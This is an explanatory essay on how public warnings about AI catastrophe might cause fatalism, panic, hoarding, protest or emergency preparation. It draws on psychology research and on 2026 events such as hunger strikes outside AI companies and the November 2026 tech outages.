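Suppose a shock has a 30% chance of ending within ten seconds, whether or not a dog presses the panel. Pressing makes no difference, so the dog has no control. If pressing raises the chance to 90%, it makes a difference of 60 percentage points. Seligman and Maier thought that the helpless dogs had learned that their actions made no difference, expected that to continue and stopped trying. Researchers soon found similar effects in people, using loud tones or unsolvable problems instead of shocks, as *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* describes.

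In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that their original theory "got it backwards". They now think that passivity is an animal's unlearned, default response to a long unpleasant experience, and that the animal can learn that it has control.

The evidence comes mainly from rats. Prolonged shocks strongly activate serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes a rat passive and fearful. If turning a wheel stops the shocks, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex detects the connection and inhibits those cells. When researchers switched off this prefrontal area, rats with a working wheel still turned it but later became as passive as rats without control. When researchers activated the area in rats that had no control, those rats later escaped normally.

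The revised theory also explains why helplessness wore off after two or three days, which would be odd if the animal had learned that it was powerless in general. The protection gained from having control can last much longer. Rats that had controlled shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later.

Applied to AI, the old theory implies that people become passive when they learn that their efforts fail. The new theory implies that weeks of frightening reading could make people passive even if nobody says that action is useless, unless they also experience some control. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment on rats. A person reading about AI can close the browser, while the rats without a working wheel had no comparable control. Control also did not protect female rats, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel by habit, without using the brain circuit that detects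 control.

### Little control and no control

*Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes helplessness as perceiving no control when control may still be possible. The dogs really had no control during the earlier shocks, so by that standard they were mistaken only in the second box, where they could have jumped the barrier.

The content writer was right that she was unlikely to make AI safe with school mathematics and some basic web design. She would have been wrong only if she had concluded that nothing she did could have any effect. Information about what they can do may be enough for people who falsely believe they have no control, but those who correctly believe they have very little need a reason to think it is worth using.

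Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend 30 hours over a year campaigning for a treaty on superintelligence. All the numbers are invented.

1. Without the campaign, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If 100,000 people each give 30 hours, the chance falls to 9%.
2. If they all contribute equally, each person lowers the chance by one percentage point divided by 100,000, which is one in ten million. The woman's own effort reduces the risk from 10% to 9.99999%.
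3. She values her own life at $10 million. A reduction of one in ten million is therefore worth $1 to her, or about three cents an hour.
4. The catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. One ten-millionth of 8 billion is 800, so her 30 hours save an average of 800 lives.

Someone with little influence over a catastrophe should stay at home if she cares only about her own survival, but she has a strong reason to campaign if she also cares about strangers. Even a small influence matters when 8 billion people are at risk. A fatalist would put her influence at exactly zero, which makes the size of the catastrophe irrelevant to the decision.

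The figure of 800 is open to doubt. The campaign might do harm, for example by producing a treaty that slows only the most careful developers. If it were as likely to raise the risk by a percentage point as to lower it by one, the average benefit would be zero. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone should base decisions on tiny chances of enormous outcomes, since a large enough imagined disaster would then justify almost any sacrifice. The woman would also never notice the difference between 10% and 9.99999%, whereas a dog feels the shock stop, so real but very small control could feel the same as none.

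Even someone who does not feel helpless may become less willing to invest in prevention. People usually value a benefit less if they might not be alive to enjoy it. If the chance of extinction is 1% every year, there is an 82% chance that humanity will still exist to benefit in 20 years. If the annual chance is 5%, that falls to 36%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who recognise a higher extinction risk therefore become more impatient, which makes investment in prevention less attractive and extinction more likely. The argument applies best to slow projects, because someone who expects a catastrophe in three years has little reason to discount a measure that could prevent it next year.

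### Fatalism and dread about climate change

An analysis of two international surveys, covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, found that people were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address climate change if they saw it as dangerous, and less likely if they believed it was unstoppable. Fatalism also altered the relationship between perceived danger and action, which is consistent with fatalism discouraging even people who are worried.

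This is the best support for LeCun's claim, but it concerns people who think the problem is unstoppable, not everyone who has heard an alarming prediction. Fatalism may also be an excuse for not acting. A driver who doesn't want to pay a carbon tax might find it convenient to believe the tax would achieve nothing. The surveys recorded beliefs people already held, so they can't show whether the fatalism or the reluctance to act came first.

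Sarah Gradidge and colleagues at Anglia Ruskin University asked 418 British adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, without tying the emotions to climate change. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026) reports that support for climate policies was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. The researchers suggested that dread combines intense fear with a sense of inevitability, which leaves people feeling powerless.

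The data support this explanation only weakly. Participants rated only the word "dread", and nobody asked whether they thought anything was inevitable. They also rated "helpless", one of the ten emotions, which had no detectable relationship with policy support, belief in climate change or effort on a tree-planting task. If dread mattered because people felt powerless, one would expect helplessness to matter too.

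Chance could explain some of the results. The researchers tested ten emotions against three outcomes, which made 30 comparisons, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant even if emotions made no difference. Together, the emotions and gender accounted for about 5% of the variation in policy support. The Confluence Lab, an American research group, found the opposite for dread, which was associated with greater environmental concern and more support for policies. The findings may conflict because the British team measured dread in general, while the Americans measured dread about the environment.

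### Beliefs about the end of the world

Someone who thinks the world will end soon does not necessarily think that nobody can stop it. Matthew Billet and colleagues separated these beliefs in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, which reports six pilot studies and a main survey of 1,409 Americans. Their questionnaire measures five things:

- how soon a person expects the end
- whether humans will cause it
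- whether a god or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal influence the person feels they have over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

About a third of the participants expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers had deliberately recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the share among all Americans may differ.

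*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. The technological risks included unregulated AI. Participants rated the seriousness of the risk and their support for extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on it.

UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought the end was near saw greater risks and supported more extreme action. Those who felt they had personal control were also more willing to accept drastic government intervention, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for neuroticism, political conservatism and belief in conspiracies.

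If expecting an early end made people give up, these results should have been the opposite. They also give some reason to doubt that impatience always weakens the wish to prevent extinction. But supporting martial law in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, and people can want the government to act while feeling unable to do anything themselves. The survey combined AI with other technological risks and did not test whether hearing a warning changes what people believe.

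People who thought the end of the world would be good were more tolerant of the risks but also more supportive of extreme action against them, which puzzled the researchers. Billet told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they think their own actions matter and expect a utopia afterwards. This might explain the tolerance, but not why they would want to prevent something they welcome.

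### Avoiding bad news and reminders of death

Some people neither act nor despair, because they avoid learning about the danger. Psychologists and economists call this information avoidance. Huntington's disease is a standard example. A genetic test can show whether a patient's child will develop this fatal brain disease, but there is no cure, and most people at risk choose not to take the test.

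Information can help someone make a better decision, but it can also make them feel worse. A person has a reason to avoid it when the distress outweighs the benefit. Suppose a nurse could find out whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% or 20%. If she would go to work, pay her rent and vote for the same party either way, knowing would have no practical benefit, and she might lose a night's sleep. She can decline to read about the risk without denying that it exists. If she later learned of something useful she could do, the same information would be worth more to her.

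The content writer, by contrast, read everything she could find, but it did not help her decide what to do. She compared the conflicting estimates to diagnoses from about thirty doctors. Both she and the nurse would look passive to an outsider, although she can't stop thinking about the danger and the nurse rarely thinks about it.

Terror management theory gives a deeper reason for avoidance. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in the 1980s that people protect themselves from the fear of death by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation. If so, a reminder of death should make them defend those beliefs more strongly. In a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, American students who had written about their own death preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly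 than other students did.

A project called Many Labs 4 later repeated this experiment in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants and found no such effect, even in laboratories that had followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and researchers still argue over how to analyse the data. Many earlier studies had reported such effects, so one failed replication doesn't refute the whole theory. But it weakens part of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for why extinction messages ranked last in their survey, which is that people avoid reminders of death.

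Other results fit the theory better. The psychologist Uri Lifshin told PsyPost that in all five of his team's studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios than people without that belief. If the theory is right, extinction should also be harder to face than ordinary death, because it would destroy the nations, families and works that people hope to leave behind. Nobody seems to have tested whether this leads people to reject warnings about AI.

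### Anger, identity and group efficacy

A single demonstrator almost never changes a law, yet millions of people demonstrate. Psychologists explain this mainly by anger about an injustice, identification with the group that suffers it, and belief that the group can succeed together. This belief is collective efficacy, which protest researchers call group efficacy. In three experiments in 2004, Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues found that anger and group efficacy independently predicted willingness to act, so an angry person may join a protest even without much hope of success.

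LeCun's claim omits anger, which can also affect whether a warning leads to action. People would have nobody to blame for an asteroid heading for Earth, but they could blame companies if warned that those companies are knowingly building something that could kill everyone, particularly if the companies' leaders agree the danger is real. So two warnings that cause equal fear might produce different amounts of protest.

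People who doubt that their group can succeed may also choose more extreme methods instead of giving up. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* (2011), Tausch, Becker and colleagues surveyed 332 German students about tuition fees, 156 Indian Muslims about their group's disadvantages and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy. They distinguished action that follows society's rules (normative) from action that breaks them, such as violence (non-normative).

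Overall, people with a stronger sense of group efficacy were more inclined towards normative action and less inclined towards non-normative action. Anger mainly predicted normative action, while contempt, in which people no longer seek to reconcile with an opponent, predicted non-normative action. Tausch and colleagues did not regard extreme action as irrational, because a group that can't win by ordinary means may hope to attract attention or provoke its opponent into overreacting.

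The evidence for the finding about low efficacy is mixed. Saab, Spears and colleagues noted in *Predicting Aggressive Collective Action* that it was statistically significant only among the German students. Other researchers found that people who justified radical action after a court ruling thought their group was *more* effective.

Saab and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had asked too general a question. Someone may think riots work but petitions don't, or the reverse, so the researchers measured the perceived efficacy of peaceful and aggressive action separately. They surveyed 308 British students in December 2010, days before Parliament voted on higher tuition fees, and analysed Palestinians' support for suicide bombings during the second intifada, the uprising of the early 2000s.

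People who thought aggression worked were more likely to favour it, and believing that peaceful action also worked did less to reduce their support. People who thought aggression was unlikely to work favoured it more if they thought peaceful action was useless too. Saab and colleagues call this a "nothing to lose" strategy, because people may prefer a small chance of change to none.

A person who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years might also feel that they have nothing to lose, even from a prison sentence. But both studies measured attitudes and intentions, mostly in conflicts where people had already suffered an injustice, and neither concerned AI. Very few people who hold such attitudes ever attack anyone, so the findings can't show who would.

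### Protests against AI companies

In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted the company to stop racing towards general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that neither company responded.

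Later protests were larger. In March 2026 nearly 200 people called on Anthropic's chief executive to commit publicly to a pause, then marched to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Futurism, *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*). Trazzi, one of the organisers, cited the risk of human extinction and called the protest the biggest on AI safety in American history up to then. In July hundreds marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*).

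AI researchers and local residents protested at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Police arrested some of the demonstrators, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike at the same building. He was still on strike on 2 December, his tenth day. He wanted Anthropic to stop using AI to build better AI, to lobby for a treaty between two countries and to warn its users directly about its product. He also asked Californians to call their governor. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quoted him as saying that "it would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for 40 days or more.

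These people are frightened of AI but are not fatalists. Callender had a theory of how his hunger strike would put pressure on the company, and he also made an ordinary appeal to a politician. Reichstadter called the world's governments "corrupt and inept", but he had said during an earlier protest over abortion rights that "civil resistance works". Saab and colleagues' two measures of efficacy make his low opinion of official channels and high opinion of direct action easier to understand than a single measure would. Tausch and colleagues' results on radical action do not explain these protests, because a hunger strike isn't aggressive and the researchers counted peaceful civil disobedience among the more moderate forms of action.

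Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike over climate change in 2022, so a warning about AI may have given a new cause to someone who was already an activist. Researchers would need to ask people about their earlier activism to learn how often warnings recruit newcomers.

A few hundred marchers are a tiny fraction of the Americans who told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. This doesn't show that the rest felt helpless, since most people never march about anything, and some may have written letters or given money instead. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) found that even committed campaigners are less willing to take drastic measures than their sense of urgency would suggest. Some of that gap comes from deliberate rules, such as PauseAI's ban on civil resistance. Reichstadter helped found a separate group, Stop AI, after he and another activist he met through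 PauseAI decided they wanted to use civil resistance.

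## Whether warnings cause panic

Yann LeCun and François Chollet thought that predictions of doom would make people passive. Officials more often worry about panic, by which they may mean disorderly flight, where frightened people run for safety without regard for anyone else; a run on goods, where shoppers empty the shelves; or a moral panic, where a society overreacts to a supposed menace, more through its newspapers and laws than through its crowds. A warning could cause one of these without the others.

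### Flight

The American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined panic in 1954 as an acute fear reaction in which people lose self-control and flee in a nonsocial and nonrational way. "Nonsocial" means that they disregard even their closest ties. A father who runs out of a burning house fits the definition if he doesn't stop for his baby, but not if he carries the baby out, however frightened he is.

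Quarantelli and his colleagues at the Disaster Research Center, which he helped found in 1963, interviewed thousands of people after floods, explosions and earthquakes and found very little panic in this sense. People usually looked for their relatives and helped the injured. They left too late more often than they fled too soon. Even in the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people, most guests left in an orderly way with the people they had come with. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements to the police and found that people pushed mainly late in the fire, near exits that were becoming impassable.

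The British psychologist John Drury argues that strangers help each other in such conditions because shared danger gives them a shared identity. When bombs exploded on three London Underground trains in July 2005, survivors who had been separate commuters began to think of everyone in the carriage as "us". Drury and his colleagues found far more reports of help than of selfishness in survivors' accounts. They also interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, and those who had felt a stronger bond with the crowd described more helping. The evidence has a weakness, since people may prefer to remember kindness and all the accounts come from survivors.

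People do sometimes flee in panic. Quarantelli thought this most likely when they believe they are about to be trapped but could still get out, feel powerless to deal with the danger in any other way, and feel that nobody will help them. Trapped miners who know there is no way out don't stampede. Crowds can also flee a danger that doesn't exist, as in November 2017, when shoppers ran from London's Oxford Street after mistaken reports of gunfire and 16 people were hurt. Their mistake was understandable after a year of terrorist attacks in Britain.

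A warning that AI may kill everyone by 2030 meets few of these conditions. It may make people feel powerless, but there is no escape route they could run to before it closes. A false report of an attack already under way is a much better test of whether a message alone can cause flight.

### Two false alarms

On 30 October 1938, CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, partly in the form of news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next morning, newspapers reported mass terror. The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that 6 million people had heard the programme, that 28% of them took it for news, and that 70% of those, or about 1.2 million people, were frightened or disturbed.

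Cantril relied on a poll from about six weeks later, when people had already read about the supposed panic. On the night of the broadcast, a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles. "Frightened or disturbed" could also describe anything from feeling uneasy for a minute to running into the street. The historian Brad Schwartz read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners had sent to Welles and to the American broadcasting regulator. Many of the writers had been badly frightened, but very few had fled. Newspapers were competing with radio for advertising, which gave them a reason to make radio look irresponsible.

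People in Hawaii received a much more believable warning on 13 January 2018. At 8.07 a.m. the state's emergency agency sent an alert to their phones saying that a ballistic missile was on its way, that they should take shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. An employee had sent it by mistake. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, longer than a missile from North Korea would have needed to reach Hawaii.

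Most people first tried to find out whether the warning was true. They checked television and social media, asked neighbours, listened for sirens and called their families, some to say goodbye. Disaster researchers call this search for confirmation "milling", and they see it after most warnings. Other people hid in bathrooms or garages, and some students ran across a university campus looking for shelter. Many did not know where to go. People were terrified, but hardly any of this behaviour was panic in Quarantelli's sense.

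The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver measured how long the anxiety lasted by counting anxious words in more than a million tweets by 14,830 users in Hawaii. These words became steadily more common until the correction. Users who had seemed calmest before the alert took the longest to settle, nearly two days. Those who had seemed most anxious ended up using fewer anxious words than before the alert, perhaps out of relief. Tweets include only what people chose to write, so some users may have stayed frightened without saying so.

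This quick recovery is a poor guide to AI, because Hawaii's residents learned within the hour that there was no missile, and nobody can give similar assurance that superintelligence will be safe. Their behaviour during the alert is a better guide. If people who thought they had minutes to live mostly rang their families, a warning about danger at the end of the decade is unlikely to cause panic.

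### How a shop runs out

A run on goods takes much less fear. Suppose a shop has 100 customers a day, each of whom buys one pack of bottled water. The shop receives 100 packs every morning and keeps 60 in reserve. On Monday, a rumour about a power cut leads 30 customers to buy two packs instead of one. On Thursday, after people have seen the shelf empty, 50 customers want two.

| Day | Packs at opening | Packs wanted | Packs left | Shortfall |
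|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 160 | 130 | 30 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 130 | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 100 | 130 | 0 | 30 |
| Thursday | 100 | 150 | 0 | 50 |

On Wednesday customers want 1.3 packs each on average, so the water runs out after about 77 customers and the other 23 find an empty shelf, even though nobody has hoarded. People who see an empty shelf tend to imagine a customer with a van buying 30 extra packs a day, which would have had the same effect. If the shop limits everyone to one pack, the daily delivery is enough again.

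The early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic in Britain followed this pattern. From 16 to 22 March 2020, supermarket spending was 49% higher than a year earlier. London Loves Business' *'What if the taps ran dry?'* cites Institute for Fiscal Studies research that found the increase came mainly from more households buying slightly more than usual, rather than from a few buying in bulk.

Someone who thinks a rumour of a blackout is nonsense still has a good reason to stock up on water if they expect their neighbours to believe it and buy water too. Sales figures therefore can't show how many people believe a warning.

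### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, several large computer systems failed within days of each other. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* lists the main ones:

- 11 November: Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. The company blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused the outage.
- 13 November: a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.
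- 16 November: a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, and United Airlines had to delay flights after a separate failure.
- 17 November: Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) reported outages.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that hackers had caused them. But there were also two real attacks that week, so people who suspected a cyberattack were only partly wrong. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system, and Matthews (2026) reported in *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* that researchers had found malicious code in website scripts associated with 178 organisations, including CNN and HSBC.

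Meanwhile, TikTok videos were falsely predicting a 90-day national blackout from 17 November. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, traced the date to a routine test of the Emergency Alert System, which the authorities had announced in September. The 90 days came from FORTRESS America, a Pentagon programme to help military bases operate for at least that long without the civilian power grid. One widely shared video used altered footage to make President Trump appear to announce the blackout, and the account that posted it also promoted cryptocurrency. *Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not* adds that Trump did declare a national emergency over threats to the power grid in August.

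David Bellinger, an analyst at the investment firm Mizuho, reported panic buying at the warehouse chain Costco, where 21 of 26 expensive generators had sold out online by 15 November, according to CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages*. He attributed the buying to tech outages and to apocalyptic talk on social media.

But the buying had begun before the outages. Costco's finance chief said demand for rice, canned goods, water, batteries and generators had strengthened towards the end of October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions*. Mizuho estimated that Costco's American sales, excluding petrol, grew by 6–7% a year in the first three weeks of October and by 11–12% in the last week, according to Realtid's *Amerikaner bunkrar förnödenheter efter avbrott*.

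That acceleration amounts to about 5% more sales than expected. An increase of that size can still empty particular shelves, because people who prepare for a blackout want the same few products. But it is far smaller than the British rise of March 2020, and early holiday shopping may account for some of it. According to RTTNews' *Costco Wholesale Sales, Comps Rise In November, Q1* (2026), Costco's American sales grew by 8.7% in November as a whole, excluding changes in petrol prices. They had grown by 8.1% in October, so any buying frenzy in the middle of November hardly affected the month's total.

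### How much of the buying was about AI

AI had some connection with the outages. Companies were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had found, and repairs can break systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this had happened at the NSA. But the FAA blamed its failure on a contractor who was upgrading a router, so AI can't explain all of the outages.

Hindustan Times' *'Blackout' conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026) reproduced a viral message predicting that hackers would attack everything online and that the internet would close for three months "while an advanced AI system fixes vulnerabilities". A very similar rumour that didn't involve AI had spread in November 2017. Johnston's *Fake Rumors Predicted Nationwide Power Outage* (2017) reported on a Facebook video which claimed that a Pentagon exercise would shut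 down the power grid and that unprepared people would be dead in three days. Like the alert test, the Pentagon exercise was real and harmless.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Jacob Coxon's thread appeared on 8 September, about seven weeks before shops noticed unusual demand. The online survival shop Survival Frog told Lotz (*Doomsday prepping goes mainstream*, 2026) that its sales rose by 450% between 27 October and 16 November compared with previous weeks. Its founder attributed the rise to the Pentagon plan and European governments' advice to keep three days of supplies. Walker reported that by 2 November a former FBI deputy director was telling Americans to take such advice seriously, and the commentator Tucker Carlson was predicting a new attack on Iran, possibly with a nuclear weapon.

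The best evidence on the other side comes from analysts at the bank Stifel, who attributed part of Costco's November growth to high-income members' fear that AI might cause the power grid to fail, according to CFi.CN's *AI电网危机恐慌下 Stifel揭秘Costco销售大增* (2026). Costco's sales data don't show why members bought what they did, so this may be a guess based on social media posts. It does suggest that fear of an AI cyberattack, for which a generator would be useful, affects shopping more than fear of extinction does.

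People also explained the outages in ways that suited their existing politics. The Trump supporter Laura Loomer called them a coordinated cyberattack and accused the government of lying. Some of Trump's opponents decided that his allies had caused the outages to advance Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, according to The Daily Beast's *Wild Trump Blackout Conspiracy Explodes After Outage Chaos*. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned Watford against treating viral posts as evidence of what the public believes. AI was probably one of several worries behind the buying, and a less important cause than war and official advice. A survey asking shoppers why they bought supplies would be better evidence than anything now available.

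### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a study of mods and rockers, two British youth groups. At Easter 1964 some of them fought and broke windows in the seaside town of Clacton. The damage was minor, but national newspapers described something close to an invasion. Politicians and magistrates then condemned a whole generation, experts offered explanations, and the police and courts became harsher. Cohen called groups cast as villains in this way "folk devils". Public attention eventually moves on from a moral panic, but any new laws and police powers may remain.

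New technologies often have the same effect. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben described how it repeats:

1. A technology becomes popular, usually with the young, and adults begin to worry about it.
2. Politicians ask scientists whether it is harmful.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they study each technology as if it were entirely new.
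4. Before they have a clear answer, another technology arrives and the worry moves to that.

One of Orben's examples is a 1941 study whose author thought more than half of the children in it were addicted to radio crime dramas. Orben mainly complains that research arrives too late to guide anyone. She doesn't argue that every fear about technology is baseless. Her account fits worries about children and chatbots better than fear of extinction, since researchers can observe children who use chatbots but can't observe a superintelligence.

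Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that AI companies feed the panic. In Cohen's model, respectable people attack a group of outsiders, whereas AI chief executives warn that their own product might destroy civilisation while asking for money and electricity to build it faster. Luccioni and LaCroix call this sophisticated marketing, because the warning implies that the product is very powerful. They add that talk of extinction distracts from pollution, surveillance and poor working conditions, and that expensive safety rules might keep out smaller competitors. In their view, protesters who speak of "AI" as a single menace unintentionally help the companies, since the word covers many unrelated systems and blaming "AI" for a failure makes it easy to forget who built and ran the system.

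They are right that company leaders have been prominent in these warnings, and several executives signed the 2023 extinction statement. But marketing can't easily explain the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Coxon, who had left their companies, or of Nate Soares, who wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also gave little support to the idea that extinction stories distract readers from present harms.

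A warning can also be both profitable and true. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when people fear fire, but fire is still a real danger. Luccioni and LaCroix describe a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms". Cohen could compare newspaper reports about Clacton with the damage done there, but the harm that Coxon and Hinton warn about would happen in the future, if at all. Calling their warnings a moral panic therefore requires assuming how large the danger is.

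Lists of past panics can mislead in the same way, because they include only the fears that now look foolish. Factory inspectors in Britain warned about asbestos dust in 1898, a century before the country banned it completely. In 2013 a report for the European Environment Agency examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and found only four that were clearly false. The researchers favoured precaution and left many cases undecided, so the share of false alarms may be higher. Neither list shows how likely warnings about AI are to be right, and an alarming tone is only weak evidence that a warning is wrong.

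### Officials who fear panic

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that officials' fear of panic can do more harm than the public does. Officials who expect people to behave badly may delay or soften bad news, leaving the public less time to protect itself. They may also frighten people needlessly, or panic themselves. Clarke and Chess called this behaviour "elite panic".

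The Chernobyl disaster shows how much harm a delay can do. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat, and they told the rest of the country very little for days. Children kept drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, and thousands later developed thyroid cancer. Officials said they had wanted to avoid panic, but they also had a habit of secrecy and strong reasons to avoid blame, so their fear of panic may have been partly an excuse. In New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, officials themselves overreacted to exaggerated reports of violence, and the mayor took police officers off rescue work to pursue looters.

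The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 is less favourable to the argument. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children living within five miles to leave, which applied to a few thousand people. About 144,000 people left. They travelled in good order, so this was not panic in Quarantelli's sense, but the advice led far more people to leave than the governor intended. Many were afraid that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor would explode. Engineers later concluded that it could not have exploded because there was too little oxygen, so reassuring people about this earlier would have been truthful and kind.

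Officials have better reason to fear a run on goods than a stampede. In September 2021 British news programmes reported, correctly, that BP was closing a few filling stations because it was short of delivery drivers. Motorists rushed to fill their tanks, and within days many stations had run out of fuel. Ministers said, also correctly, that refineries had plenty, but that gave motorists no reason not to queue. Hiding the driver shortage might have prevented the run, but only if nobody had leaked it.

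In November 2026, officials were right to deny the claim of a 90-day blackout. They had evidence, and the date named in the claim passed without a blackout. Some other reassurances were much weaker. Asked about the outages, Trump said "Things like that happen. It's fine," which gave worried people nothing to check. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Americans that they did not need to stockpile, but also passed on an unnamed source's theory that superintelligence had caused the outages, according to The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Unravels With Bizarre Series of Outage Conspiracies*. Tricia McLaughlin, a former spokesperson for his department, complained publicly that the government was telling people too little.

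Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, gave people more information. In NBC Palm Springs' *Social Media Algorithms Fuel Conspiracy Theories Amid Recent Tech Outages* (2026), he said that outages could continue over the coming months because companies were using AI to find security flaws and hurrying to repair them. He also said basic emergency preparedness remained important and suggested keeping paper copies of account information. A listener whose bank was offline the next morning would have had an ordinary explanation for it.

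## Emergency supplies and other household preparation

Most people who hear advice like Chris Krebs's agree with it but do little about it. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) covered 10,791 adults between February and May 2026. It found that 74% thought people could take effective action to prepare for emergencies, and 61% felt capable of doing so. Only 13% thought their own household was largely or totally prepared, and half said it was slightly prepared or not prepared at all.

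### Where people drop out

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) uses decades of research on floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and chemical accidents to describe the steps between receiving a warning and taking protective action. For example, a family might hear on the news that hackers using AI could shut down the power grid.

1. They notice the warning and understand it. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings that most residents missed because they listened to Spanish-language stations.
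2. They decide whether the threat is real. People tend to go on treating their surroundings as normal even when there is evidence that something is wrong.
3. They judge whether it would harm them personally.
4. They look for things they could do, by remembering past emergencies, reading official advice or watching the neighbours.
5. They compare these options with each other and with carrying on as usual. A good option protects people without costing much money, time or effort.
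6. They act, if they think they need to act now and nothing stands in their way.

Few people go through every step in order. Someone who trusts the speaker completely may go straight from the first to the last. Others can't answer the question at one step, so they look for more information, and some keep looking until it is too late to act. The content writer who compared experts' conflicting estimates of AI risk was stuck in this kind of search.

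The sixth step is especially hard when a warning has no deadline. People in a hurricane's path often leave at the last minute, but they know roughly when it will arrive. A forecast of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years gives people no reason to buy water this week instead of next month. Lindell and Perry found that people in this position tend to watch and wait until the danger is close. Warnings about AI also lack a date to act by, even when they mention the end of the decade.

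Some people start buying emergency supplies but don't finish. In *Action stations*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Driscoll (2026) recalled hearing in 2022 that Russia had put its nuclear forces on alert. He bought batteries, candles, a camping light and a power pack, but then his attention drifted and he never got round to buying tinned food, water or iodine tablets.

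Others want to prepare but can't. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Hanelere yapılan 72 saatlik acil çağrı engele takıldı*, 29% of people in the British survey said they could not afford to store food, 25% worried that it would go out of date, 23% did not know how to prepare and 18% lacked storage space. A more frightening warning would not remove these obstacles.

### What predicts preparation

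Concern about a danger does not reliably predict who prepares for it. Most of the studies that Lindell and Perry reviewed found that people who saw a greater risk were more likely to evacuate or take precautions, but several found no connection. In one American community beside petrochemical plants, researchers surveyed 400 residents by telephone in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' opinions of protective actions and their beliefs about what other people expected of them predicted their decisions, but their perception of the threat did not.

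The British surveys are consistent with this. The share of people who thought a war was likely to affect their local area within two years rose from 19% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, while the share who felt largely or totally prepared stayed at 13%. These national totals can't show whether the people who became more worried were the ones who prepared.

Experience makes danger more believable, but it doesn't always lead to preparation. The University of Leeds' *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready* (2026) found that people who had suffered from bad weather consistently saw it as a greater risk across countries, but the link between experience and feeling prepared varied by country. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by AI, so most people's nearest experience is an ordinary power cut or a day when their bank was offline.

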